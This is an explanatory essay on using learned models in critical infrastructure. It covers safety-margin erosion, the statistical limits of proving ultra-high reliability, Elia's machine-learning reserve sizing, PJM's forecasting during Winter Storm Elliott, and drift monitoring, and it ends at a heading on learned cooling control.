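# AI in critical infrastructure: checking short-term gains against long-term safety risks

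## Safety margins and why early results cannot show that they hold

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, gas, transport and nuclear plants, whose failure would endanger the public or halt essential services. Their operators have long relied on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Some of the programs in or around that equipment are now learned models, which are fitted to data instead of following rules written by engineers. Operators use them to forecast demand and wind and solar output, find defects in images of track and power lines, predict which pump or transformer will soon need repair, and advise control room staff. In some plants, a learned model sets the controls directly.

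Operators adopt AI tools to save money, fuel or labour, and the savings usually appear within months, while any loss of safety takes longer to appear. Infrastructure runs with a safety margin, which is the distance between its normal operation and the point at which it fails or causes harm. This margin includes spare generating capacity, backup pumps, inspections that nearly always find nothing, and staff who can run the plant by hand. On an ordinary day these all look like waste, so they are obvious things to cut. Margin erosion is the gradual loss of safety margin with no visible failure while it happens.

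Showing that a margin still holds requires assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety before and during its use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance similarly, with two qualifications that matter for infrastructure. Confidence in the system must last "throughout its lifecycle", and it extends only to operation within a defined scope. A successful trial covers only the first months of the lifecycle and the part of the scope that the weather in those months tested.

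### How margins erode

An operator can deliberately reduce a safety margin. Suppose a utility inspects a line every year and finds nothing wrong for five years, so someone proposes inspecting it every eighteen months. Again nothing goes wrong, and the next proposal extends the interval further. An AI tool strengthens the case for each cut, since a better forecast or defect detector does justify some reduction. But it is hard to determine how much, and a clean record is only weak evidence.

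Drift can reduce a safety margin without anyone deciding to reduce it. Drift is a fall in a model's accuracy because the world, the equipment or the data have changed since its training. A demand forecaster trained before heat pumps became common in a city may misjudge cold evenings, and a vibration monitor may give wrong readings for a pump after a technician moves the sensor. Average accuracy can remain acceptable because most days still resemble the training data, while the errors are concentrated in the unusual conditions that the margin is meant to cover.

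The fallback is the simpler controller, procedure or human operator that takes over when the AI fails or someone switches it off, and it can become less reliable through disuse. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand may get slower and less confident at it, a risk that several governments raise in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control. A standby controller may still have settings from before the plant was changed. A manual procedure may refer to a valve that has been removed, or depend on a night shift that no longer exists.

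These losses compound. A smaller reserve is tolerable if the backup starts, and a backup that might not start is tolerable if the operator responds quickly. Each department can check its own safeguard, assume the others will work, and find the result acceptable.

### Rasmussen's account of migration towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory to explain in general terms why competent organisations let this happen. He pictured a work system as a space bounded by economic failure, a workload that staff will not accept, and unsafe operation. Procedures do not settle every detail, so people inside the space have a good deal of freedom to try things out. Rasmussen compared the resulting small variations to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. On their own, these variations would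 have no overall direction. But managers push steadily for lower cost and staff steadily look for less effort, and both pressures are likely to make work migrate systematically towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this only while they continue.

Defence in depth, which protects a hazardous process with several layers of safeguards, makes the migration harder to see. When someone breaches one layer, the others still hold and no accident follows. One department's distance from the boundary therefore depends on what other departments have done to their layers. In a diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, Rasmussen traced the capsizing to decisions about added equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and crew working patterns. Several people in different parts of the business had each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see the whole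 system. He concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time where cost pressure dominates, and that if one precaution prevents an accident, another cause will probably produce it later.

Rasmussen wrote about people, but his argument extends easily to AI. An optimising program automates the search for cheaper ways to operate, and it responds only to boundaries that its designers wrote into it or that appear in its data.

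Rasmussen's account is hard to test because his evidence comes from reports on accidents, among them Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so it leaves out organisations that faced the same pressure for decades and stayed safe. Investigators can nearly always find cost savings that look like migration after a disaster, but a clean record beforehand doesn't show whether an organisation is far from the boundary or right beside it. Rasmussen also remarked that tighter coupling between systems was making it harder to evaluate models through small local experiments. Researchers could still measure parts of the account by tracking inspection intervals, reserve levels or the number of disabled alarms across utilities under different cost pressure. Without such data, the model is a good reason to measure safety margins, but it is not evidence that a given utility is losing them.

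He thought that widening a safety margin tends to disappoint because people adapt and use up the extra room. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly and make it visible to the people who work near it. This remedy also depends on measurement, and making the boundary visible takes far more effort than making savings visible.

### A month for the saving, 30,000 years for the failure

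Suppose a learned controller cuts a plant's daily energy use by 5% on average, and the daily figure scatters around that average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the saving (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect where none exists (the significance level). The number of days required is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31,

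where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula treats the days as independent and the plant's normal consumption as known. Dropping either assumption costs time, but not much. If each day resembles the one before with a correlation of 0.5, the requirement roughly triples, to 94 days. If the engineer has to measure normal consumption as well, by running some days with the controller and some without, about 63 independent days of each will do. Either way the answer arrives within half a year.

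An operator might want to keep the chance of a certain failure below 1 in 10,000 per facility per year. If the true chance is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n facility-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). A failure-free record of that length rules out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest p not ruled out is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) shows more generally that N failure-free samples establish ε as an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 facility-years without a failure.

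| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate that the record leaves open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 plant for 31 days | about 35 a year |
| 1 plant for 10 years | 3 in 10 per year |
| 100 plants for 10 years | 3 in 1,000 per year |
| 1,000 plants for 30 years | 1 in 10,000 per year |

The month that established the saving, if it passed without a failure, rules out only failure rates higher than about one every ten days. Even a large erosion of the safety margin could go unnoticed for years. If a plant's annual risk of failure had grown a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the plant would still have a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure.

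The figure of 30,000 facility-years is a minimum, because a single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000. Even a type of plant twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 facility-years without a failure.

The same calculation applies to autonomous vehicles. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, that 95% confidence in a fatality rate near 1 in 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of test driving. That is 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. Dividing three by 275 million gives approximately that fatality rate.

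Tools that search for faults automatically look for counterexamples, which, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, prove that a failure can happen but don't show how often it does. If a search finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes an aircraft's ground warning sound too late, the engineers know what to repair, but they still have no failure rate to compare with a requirement, before or after the repair. Random sampling can provide one, but a fault that affects one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear even once.

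All of these numbers are also optimistic because they depend on the assumption that facility-years are interchangeable, with the same software and equipment, conditions that represent future ones, and outcomes that do not depend on one another. A hundred plants in one region that go through the same mild winter do not provide a hundred independent observations of winter conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

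### The 1993 arguments about software

Two 1993 papers turned this kind of arithmetic into a general argument about critical software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no belief either way about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it survives a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A controller that has run for one year without failure therefore has an even chance of getting through a second, and it would need 99 years without failure to have a 99% chance of getting through the next.

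One civil aviation requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. An observer with no prior knowledge of a system would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure to expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the first failure. Testing adds less than one might hope even for a better-informed observer. In one worked example, someone who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe that figure before the test begins.

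Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, a test on one unit would take over a million years on average to produce its first failure. With 10,000 units, it would take 114 years. They defined "ultrareliability" as a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A target of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a good deal of infrastructure falls in the same range as their aircraft.

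Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, with about 340,000 years of testing to find the last fault alone. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it did not. Retraining a learned model raises the same problem, because the failure-free record is from the earlier version.

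Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because its benefit depends on versions failing independently, and a test that could establish independence at the required level would take as long as the test that redundancy was supposed to replace. Butler and Finelli took three versions of a program, written by separate teams, with a vote among their outputs. If each version errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two versions err together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, this gives roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence allows. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder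 than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. An AI controller and its fallback may have the same problem, because freak weather that makes the controller fail may also be something the fallback's designers did not anticipate.

Butler and Finelli found one exception: a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could, in principle, be tested on the required number of cases in 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight control handles ten or more inputs a second, but some utility software does work at a daily pace. Computers have also become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging each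 output can be trusted. A simulator built from twenty ordinary years will not include the kind of severe storm that the system most needs to be tested against, however many times it runs.

They stood by their basic message but clarified that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how much confidence the decision needs.

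How engineers should respond to the limit is still disputed. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults and want better working practices instead. Others cite the infeasibility result in defence of existing certification, which in civil aviation relied on good practice and set no numerical target for software errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini answer both camps that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and that nobody can say which practices work better without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They seem right. If the evidence supports only a modest claim, the people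 who put the system into service should know that they are deciding what risk is acceptable.

### What prior evidence, near misses and design can carry

Few engineers would rely on operating hours alone to judge safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that assessors must rigorously combine operational test results with other evidence. This can be prior knowledge, incidents short of an accident, or design features. Each kind of evidence depends on assumptions that a clean operating record cannot confirm.

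The modern treatment of prior knowledge is called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts from a complete description of what an assessor believes about the failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version starts from a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as 80% confidence that the rate meets a design target, and finds the least favourable result among all the complete descriptions that fit them. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst cases of this kind for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

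A good record in one context can raise confidence in a system used in another, but only up to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new operating context, with a prior confidence of 80%. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new context alone, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. This limit depends on the prior beliefs, and a longer record from the old context cannot raise it. A utility that buys a controller with an excellent record at other operators' plants faces much the same limit.

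The initial 80% often comes from the supplier's record, which Littlewood and Strigini show justifies only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%. Even this is generous, because "success" means that the earlier products met the extreme requirement, and usually nobody has established that they did.

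*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests might supply a thousand flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million. But certifiers at first need only enough evidence for perhaps six months with a small fleet, not for the whole life of the type. Those six months then support the next six with a larger fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) developed this into a policy for staged roll-out that limits the early risk. The policy suits a utility with many similar sites, but it requires some justified probability at the outset that the software has no dangerous fault. It also requires each stage to resemble the next, so a mild first year does not justify expansion into a harsher region. People who live near the first sites also bear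 a risk before there is evidence about it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing number of failure-free runs eventually lowers confidence if the assessor cannot rule out that the outcome of one run depends on the last and adopts the most cautious beliefs that fit the facts. This is a worst case, and a utility need not plan around it, but it is a reason not to treat every additional month without failures as additional proof.

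Near misses are more common than accidents, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest or smallest values in a sample, can use them to estimate how likely an accident is. In the road example in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, researchers record the time by which vehicles miss each other, where a value below zero means a crash. They fit a curve to the narrowest misses and use it to estimate the probability of a crash. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes similar work that predicts collisions from records of ordinary driving. A utility could do the same with the lowest spare capacity each week, or the smallest gap between a temperature and its limit.

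The method requires that the extremes be independent and come from one stable process, and that an accident be a more extreme version of a near miss. The last condition is reasonable for a reserve that shrinks slowly, where near misses may be the best early warning available, but it often fails for software faults. Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a program's output can jump when it receives a specific, non-obvious combination of inputs, with no build-up of stress beforehand. For example, if a controller's temperature sensor gets stuck at a reading well within limits, the controller may go from a wide safety margin to none with no near misses in its log.

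The log can be misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. Four failures in 50,000 decisions might be two false alarms and two missed dangers, or four missed dangers. If the log does not distinguish them, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make a dangerously optimistic claim. Utilities that want to use near misses as evidence later have to decide what to record before the system goes live.

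Arguments based on a system's design are most convincing in conventional engineering. The load on a bridge can be measured on a single scale, so a builder can add a safety margin by making the bridge stronger than the largest expected load requires. Software has no such single measure of stress. Keeping changes to a trusted design small helps, provided that engineers understand how the parts interact. Mathematical proof also helps, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and someone must show that the description matches the real plant. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Engineers can set out such assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

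The most practical design approach is to rely less on the complicated component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. The same approach can reduce the 30,000 facility-years of evidence to a manageable amount. Suppose a simple protective device, separate from the learned controller, shuts the plant down whenever it nears a dangerous state. If the controller causes such a state at most once in ten years, and the device fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000 per year. By the rule of three, supporting these claims with 95% confidence each requires 30 facility-years without a dangerous state for the controller and 3,000 successful tests for the device. The confidence that both claims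 hold is then at least 90%.

An operator could collect both records within a few years. The multiplication is valid only if the 3,000 tests resemble the situations the controller will create, including those in which one faulty sensor feeds both the controller and the device. The device must also stay in the condition in which it was tested, which depends on maintenance budgets.

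## Machine learning that sets electricity reserves

Spare generating capacity is one of the few safety margins that operators calculate explicitly, in megawatts (MW). A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, because a mismatch shifts its frequency from the normal value, and a large enough shift makes equipment disconnect. Operating reserves are power stations, batteries and large consumers that stand ready to change their output or consumption at short notice when a forecast is wrong or a plant fails. Upward reserve covers a shortage of power, and downward reserve covers a surplus. Grid operators rarely need the full amount but must secure it every day.

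Belgium's grid operator, Elia, used to set its upward reserve once a year. Since 2020 it has recalculated the requirement every day, partly with machine learning models. The calculation covers the reserve that returns the grid to balance after a disturbance. Part of this reserve responds automatically within 5 minutes, and the rest responds to manual instructions within 12.5 minutes.

### How Elia calculates the reserve

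Elia (2024) describes the method, including the software settings, in rules it drew up for approval by CREG, the Belgian energy regulator. Before 7 a.m. each day, Elia estimates the risk of imbalance for every quarter-hour of the next day. It starts from two years of records of the gap between supply and demand. Eight features describe the conditions in each quarter-hour: forecasts of onshore wind, offshore wind, solar power and total demand, the predicted rates of change of solar power and demand, the temperature, and the time of day.

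Elia then uses two simple algorithms to select past quarter-hours that resemble the one it is preparing for. The first, k-means clustering, sorts the records into 15 groups by similarity of conditions, and Elia takes the group that matches tomorrow's forecast. The second selects the 3,500 records nearest to the forecast, about 5% of the two years of data. Elia pools the two selections, counting a record twice if it appears in both. The imbalances in the pool give a probability distribution for tomorrow's forecasting errors.

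Elia accounts for sudden plant failures separately. It removes them from the records because two years contain too few to be representative, and instead uses assumed failure rates, such as 5.2 outages a year for a combined-cycle gas plant, each lasting eight hours. It then combines the outage distribution with the one from the remaining records, splits the result into shortages and surpluses, and takes the 99th percentile of each.

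Elia compares this learned estimate with two floors and uses the highest of the three numbers, so the reserve cannot fall below either floor even if the model underestimates the risk. One floor is the largest single loss that could occur, such as losing the biggest plant in operation or Nemo Link, the power cable to Great Britain. The other is the reserve that would have covered 99% of the imbalances in the past two years, including those caused by plant failures and exceptional events. In an explanatory note on the rules, Elia (2023) reports that the learned estimate for upward reserve is typically below one of the floors, so it seldom determines the size of that reserve.

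The learned estimate matters more for downward reserve. If Nemo Link fails while Belgium is exporting, the country suddenly has a surplus, so Elia sets a high floor whenever it expects exports. When it expects imports, there is no such floor and the learned estimate sets the reserve. The floor protects less than it appears to, because Elia relies on an outside supplier's machine learning forecast to predict the direction of flow. Between August 2020 and March 2021, 92% of the definite forecasts were correct. Another 3% of cases were too close to call, and Elia covers both directions when that happens. But whenever the cable exports after a definite forecast of imports, the floor is missing even though a cable failure would cause a surplus.

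Elia held the requirement for automatic reserve at 117 MW in each direction until it could introduce a machine learning method. CREG had asked for a change of method, according to Elia's proposal (Elia, 2023), and approved the new one in July 2023. Elia planned to publish the new method's results daily for three months in 2024 without acting on them, then switch to it on 1 October. The method uses gradient tree boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Elia trains 400 trees for each direction to predict a level that 99% of simulated activations would not exceed. If the prediction is too low, manual reserve makes up the difference, so the total reserve stays the same but more of it responds slowly.

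The automatic requirement also depends on past performance. Elia multiplies it by one factor for the last twelve months and another for the last month, each between 80% and 120%, according to how well Belgium kept its balance compared with European targets. Poor control raises the requirement, and good control can lower it by up to 36%, which leaves a smaller margin. In provisional figures for 2018, Belgium exceeded the wider of two limits on imbalance in 614 quarter-hours, out of a permitted 1,752. Such results would put the yearly factor at its minimum of 80%. The reduction reverses if control gets worse, and the requirement cannot fall below 64% of the method's own average over a year. However, that lower limit would also fall if the estimates declined gradually.

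In a proof of concept for the Belgian system, daily sizing reduced the average capacity to be contracted and made reliability easier to manage. Machine learning probably accounts for only part of these improvements. As long as the floors determine the upward reserve, savings in that reserve come from updating the floors daily, for example when the largest plant is closed for maintenance.

### What the regulator approves and receives

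CREG, the regulator, must approve the sizing method and any change to it. Under the purchasing rules that Elia (2021) proposed, Elia must also notify CREG immediately of the resulting reserve volumes. It sends CREG monthly and yearly reports on how well it controlled imbalances. If Elia has to start generating units outside the normal reserve process, it must submit a report within 15 working days covering the event, Elia's calculations and the lessons it learned.

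Regulatory review can also reduce a safety margin. CREG asked Elia to lower the historical floor to account for imbalance netting, in which neighbouring grids cancel out each other's opposite imbalances. Elia disagreed with CREG's interpretation of the European rules but accepted the change because it expected no practical effect in the short term. At the time, other parts of the calculation determined the reserve, so the lower floor would reduce it only if those results fell below the original floor.

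CREG's reports on control quality cover the whole system, including the floors, the operators and the help from neighbouring grids, so they can look good even when the learned estimate is poor. Testing the estimate itself requires comparing its past predictions with what then happened, which is called back-testing.

### Back-testing a 99% target

A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so 99% coverage allows shortfalls in about 350 of them. If shortages and surpluses are equally common, Elia's method of taking the 99th percentile of each allows about 175 shortfalls in each direction. Shortfalls this frequent can be tested in about a year, but failures rare enough to need the rule of three would take far longer to count.

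The test should count a shortfall whenever the imbalance exceeds the learned estimate, even if a floor set the actual reserve higher. Floors often exceed the estimate, so comparing the imbalance with the actual reserve would mostly test the floors. Elia would therefore need to log the learned estimate every day. The test should also include days with plant failures and market disruptions, even though Elia removes them from the training data.

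If shortfalls were independent, the yearly number would have a standard deviation of √(35,040 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 18.6. A model with exactly 99% coverage would have between 314 and 387 shortfalls in 95% of years. A higher count would be evidence that the true coverage was below 99%.

In practice, errors cluster. If a weather front arrives three hours late, the wind forecast can be wrong for twelve quarter-hours in a row. The expected number of shortfalls is still 350, but they come from fewer separate events, so the total varies more by chance. *Analysis of the French system imbalance* (Dumas, Finet and colleagues, 2025), from the French grid operator RTE, includes earlier imbalances among the variables it examines, as part of work towards a new way of sizing reserves.

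| How shortfalls occur | Expected events a year | Shortfalls in about 95% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, one quarter-hour at a time | 350 | 314 to 387 |
| In runs of two hours | 44 | about 250 to 450 |
| In runs of a whole day | 3 or 4 | about 100 to 770 |

These ranges assume that runs are independent and equally long, which is still optimistic. With two-hour runs, a model whose true coverage was only 98.5% would stay below the upper limit in roughly one year in seven. If its errors were independent, it would almost never do so. A tester who ignores clustering may also reject a good model after one unlucky spring.

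Clustering is easy to detect. If shortfalls were independent, only three or four a year would immediately follow another. If a hundred do, the tester should count episodes instead of quarter-hours and collect several years of them.

The count also doesn't measure the size of each shortfall. Suppose that in one year the reserve is 10 MW too small in 350 quarter-hours, which leaves 875 megawatt-hours of imbalance uncovered. In another year it is 10 MW too small in 320 quarter-hours and 1,000 MW too small in 30 more, all on one winter evening and night. The uncovered energy rises to 8,300 megawatt-hours, but both years have 350 shortfalls and pass the test. A useful back-test therefore also reports the largest shortfall, the average shortfall and the total uncovered energy.

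The choice of 99% is open to argument. Nordic grid operators settled on 99.5% for a regional minimum reserve after finding that values of 99% or less consistently threatened security limits, according to *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026*, on the website of ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency. Their result shows that half a percentage point can matter, but it does not prove that Elia's target is too low, because they measure a different quantity. Any such target also leaves open what happens in the remaining quarter-hours, which is when a blackout would begin.

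### PJM's forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott tested forecasts and reserves across the eastern United States in December 2022. PJM, the largest American grid operator, forecasts demand to decide which plants need to be ready, and reserves have to cover any errors in the forecast.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how the operator makes these forecasts. PJM combines three commercial weather forecasts and feeds them to several models trained on three years of data. It then takes a weighted average of the models' results to produce a single forecast, which it updates every hour. Staff adjust the next day's figure by hand, using what they know of each model's biases. They take particular care over holidays, when schools and businesses close and the models make larger errors.

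On 22 December, PJM staff raised their peak forecast for 23 December from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. Their preliminary peak forecast for 24 December was 124,000 MW. During the 23rd, while they were working on the forecast for the 24th, demand was lower than expected. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so on the 24th.

The cold was about to raise electricity demand by more than the holiday lowered it. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports that the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours on 23 December, the most dramatic drop in a decade according to PJM. At 5:45 that morning, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8:00 the next day, which Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance lists with an error of −8.62%. If the percentage is relative to actual demand, demand was about 131,000 MW and the forecast was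 about 11,000 MW too low, enough to power about nine million homes by Energy Connects' rule of thumb for the region.

PJM's models count as learned models in the broad sense. In describing the process, PJM does not specify their type, which could be anything from simple regression to neural networks, or separate the models' errors from the effect of staff adjustments. Even so, the three years of recent training data suggest a weakness. If the fall in temperature was the steepest in ten years, the data contained nothing like it. They also included only three Christmases, too few for a model to learn much about how extreme cold and a holiday combine. The staff had the same problem, and when the evidence was ambiguous they chose the explanation they had seen before.

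The forecast was only part of the problem. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, PJM attributed the strain to rapidly falling temperatures on a holiday weekend, which pushed demand to a level unprecedented for December, and to an unexpectedly large number of plants that were unavailable or failed to perform. Before the storm, PJM had assumed that frozen wells might cut Appalachian gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, a typical cold-weather loss, but the actual loss was closer to 10 billion. Owners of 99% of the generation had confirmed completing a winter checklist, yet 70.5% of the generating units that had not run in the previous four weeks suffered a forced outage.

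FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards, also investigated the wider grid. Their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) counts 1,702 generating units in the eastern grid that failed, lost output or did not start. At their peak, these failures removed 90,500 MW. The report traces them to mechanical and electrical faults, freezing, and fuel problems. Several operators in the southeast cut power to customers by more than 5,400 MW in total, the largest controlled disconnection in the history of the eastern grid. PJM avoided disconnecting customers. A better forecast would have given PJM more time to get plants ready, but it would not have thawed equipment or restored the gas supply.

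Failures on this scale also cast doubt on Elia's assumption that each plant fails independently of the others and at a constant rate. If twenty gas plants each had 5.2 independent eight-hour outages a year, five or more would be out at the same time for about one second a year on average. In PJM, 23% of power plants failed in one storm. The floors offer limited help, since one covers a single large loss and the other is based on only the previous two years. Elia has separate procedures for exceptional events, and it deliberately handles one kind of simultaneous failure, the shutdown of offshore wind farms in a storm, outside the reserve calculation. It considers the most powerful storms predictable at least a few hours ahead. Safety during such events therefore depends on people recognising them in time, and the 99% target has little effect on it.

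By January 2024, PJM and its members had adopted the 30 recommendations in PJM's report as action items, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024). Forecasting in severe weather has remained difficult. PJM's error for hourly peaks was just 1.17% in November 2025, according to the news digest in RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). In a winter storm in late January 2026, its errors were relatively high again, but this time it overestimated demand, which is safer than underestimating it but can mean paying for plants that nobody needs. Because PJM had underestimated demand during Elliott, the errors from the two storms would partly cancel out in an average of signed errors.

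Grid operators differ in how much they use machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists only two current uses: a tool that forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and another that detects unusual price movements. It describes many more as possibilities.

### Monitoring for drift

After Elliott, an expert named Silverstein told S&P Global that average percentage error, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, was "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Arithmetic supports her. If a forecast has an average error of 1.17% in ordinary hours and 8.62% during a 24-hour storm, its average for the whole year is 1.19%, an increase too small for a manager to notice.

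Averages can conceal a gradual change in the extreme imbalances that reserves exist to cover. In Belgium's records, the average size of imbalances rose about 2% between 2014 and 2018, from 112.5 to 115.0 MW. Over the same period, the 1st percentile, which marks the most extreme imbalances in one direction, grew about 10%, from 366 to 402 MW.

An operator can monitor drift before any error occurs by comparing new inputs with the training data. It checks each feature separately and then the combination, because the data may include many cold days and many public holidays but hardly any very cold public holidays. This matters for Elia's nearest-neighbour method, which always returns 3,500 past quarter-hours, even when none of them resembles tomorrow. The resulting estimate looks like any other day's. If Elia recorded how far those neighbours were from tomorrow's conditions, an unusually large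 distance would warn staff a day ahead that the estimate had little evidence behind it.

Inputs can stay within their usual range while their effect changes. PJM watches for this because rooftop solar panels, data centres and new appliances alter how much electricity people draw from the grid at a given temperature. The next step is therefore to track the direction and size of errors as well as the number of shortfalls. One month is too short to judge by. At 99% coverage, it should contain about 29 shortfalls, but if they come in two-hour runs, anything from none to 56 is normal. A running total of the excess over the expected number works better because a small but persistent excess adds up.

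Regular retraining reduces drift, but slowly. Elia retrains its reserve models every month on two years of data, so new conditions make up about 4% of the data after one month and half after a year. Retraining also removes old extreme events, such as a severe cold spell, from the data after about two years, so the next model has no example of them. Operators can guard against this by keeping a permanent archive of difficult days and testing every new version on it, alongside an older version for comparison.

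To test extremes separately, the operator selects the coldest days, the fastest temperature changes, storms and holidays, and reports the errors for each group. These groups are small, so even after ten extreme days without a shortfall, the failure rate could still be as high as about one such day in four, at 95% confidence. Replaying older storms through the current model adds cases, but someone has to adjust the records for plants and wind farms that did not exist at the time. The results are rough, but they cover the conditions that matter most.

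The operator also needs a trigger for returning to a fixed reserve. Joint guidance from several governments advises operators to monitor drift, but monitoring achieves little unless a bad result leads to action. For technical problems such as missing data or a computer failure, Elia already falls back to the nearest-neighbour method alone, and then to a single distribution based on all the records. This fallback would not activate if the model ran smoothly but gave poor estimates. A drift trigger might be a forecast further from the training data than any past day, a set number of excess shortfalls in three months, or a single shortfall above a set size. Staff should agree these limits before the model goes into service, because each return to the fixed reserve costs money and someone can always argue that the latest error was a one-off.

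The fixed reserve also has to be large enough for the conditions that activate it. A fixed reserve based on all the records reflects mostly ordinary days, so before a storm it may be smaller than the learned estimate it replaces. The operator can avoid this by using whichever is higher, but would then pay for extra reserve on days when it is probably most expensive.

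## Learned control of cooling plants

Elia's model sets a reserve once a day, so staff have hours to notice a strange result. A model that controls a cooling plant changes equipment settings every few minutes, often before anyone has looked at the new ones. Cooling is an obvious place to save money, since it uses about 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, but servers overheat within minutes when it stops.

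Britain designated data centres critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, according to CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*. A bill on cyber security and resilience would also make them an essential service in law. The UK government justifies this change by noting that 62% of large British businesses rely on data centres. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing load for standalone centres and 10 megawatts for centres that a company runs for itself. The bill counts cooling as part of the data centre. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later in 2026, with the duties to follow through secondary legislation.

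### Google's controller

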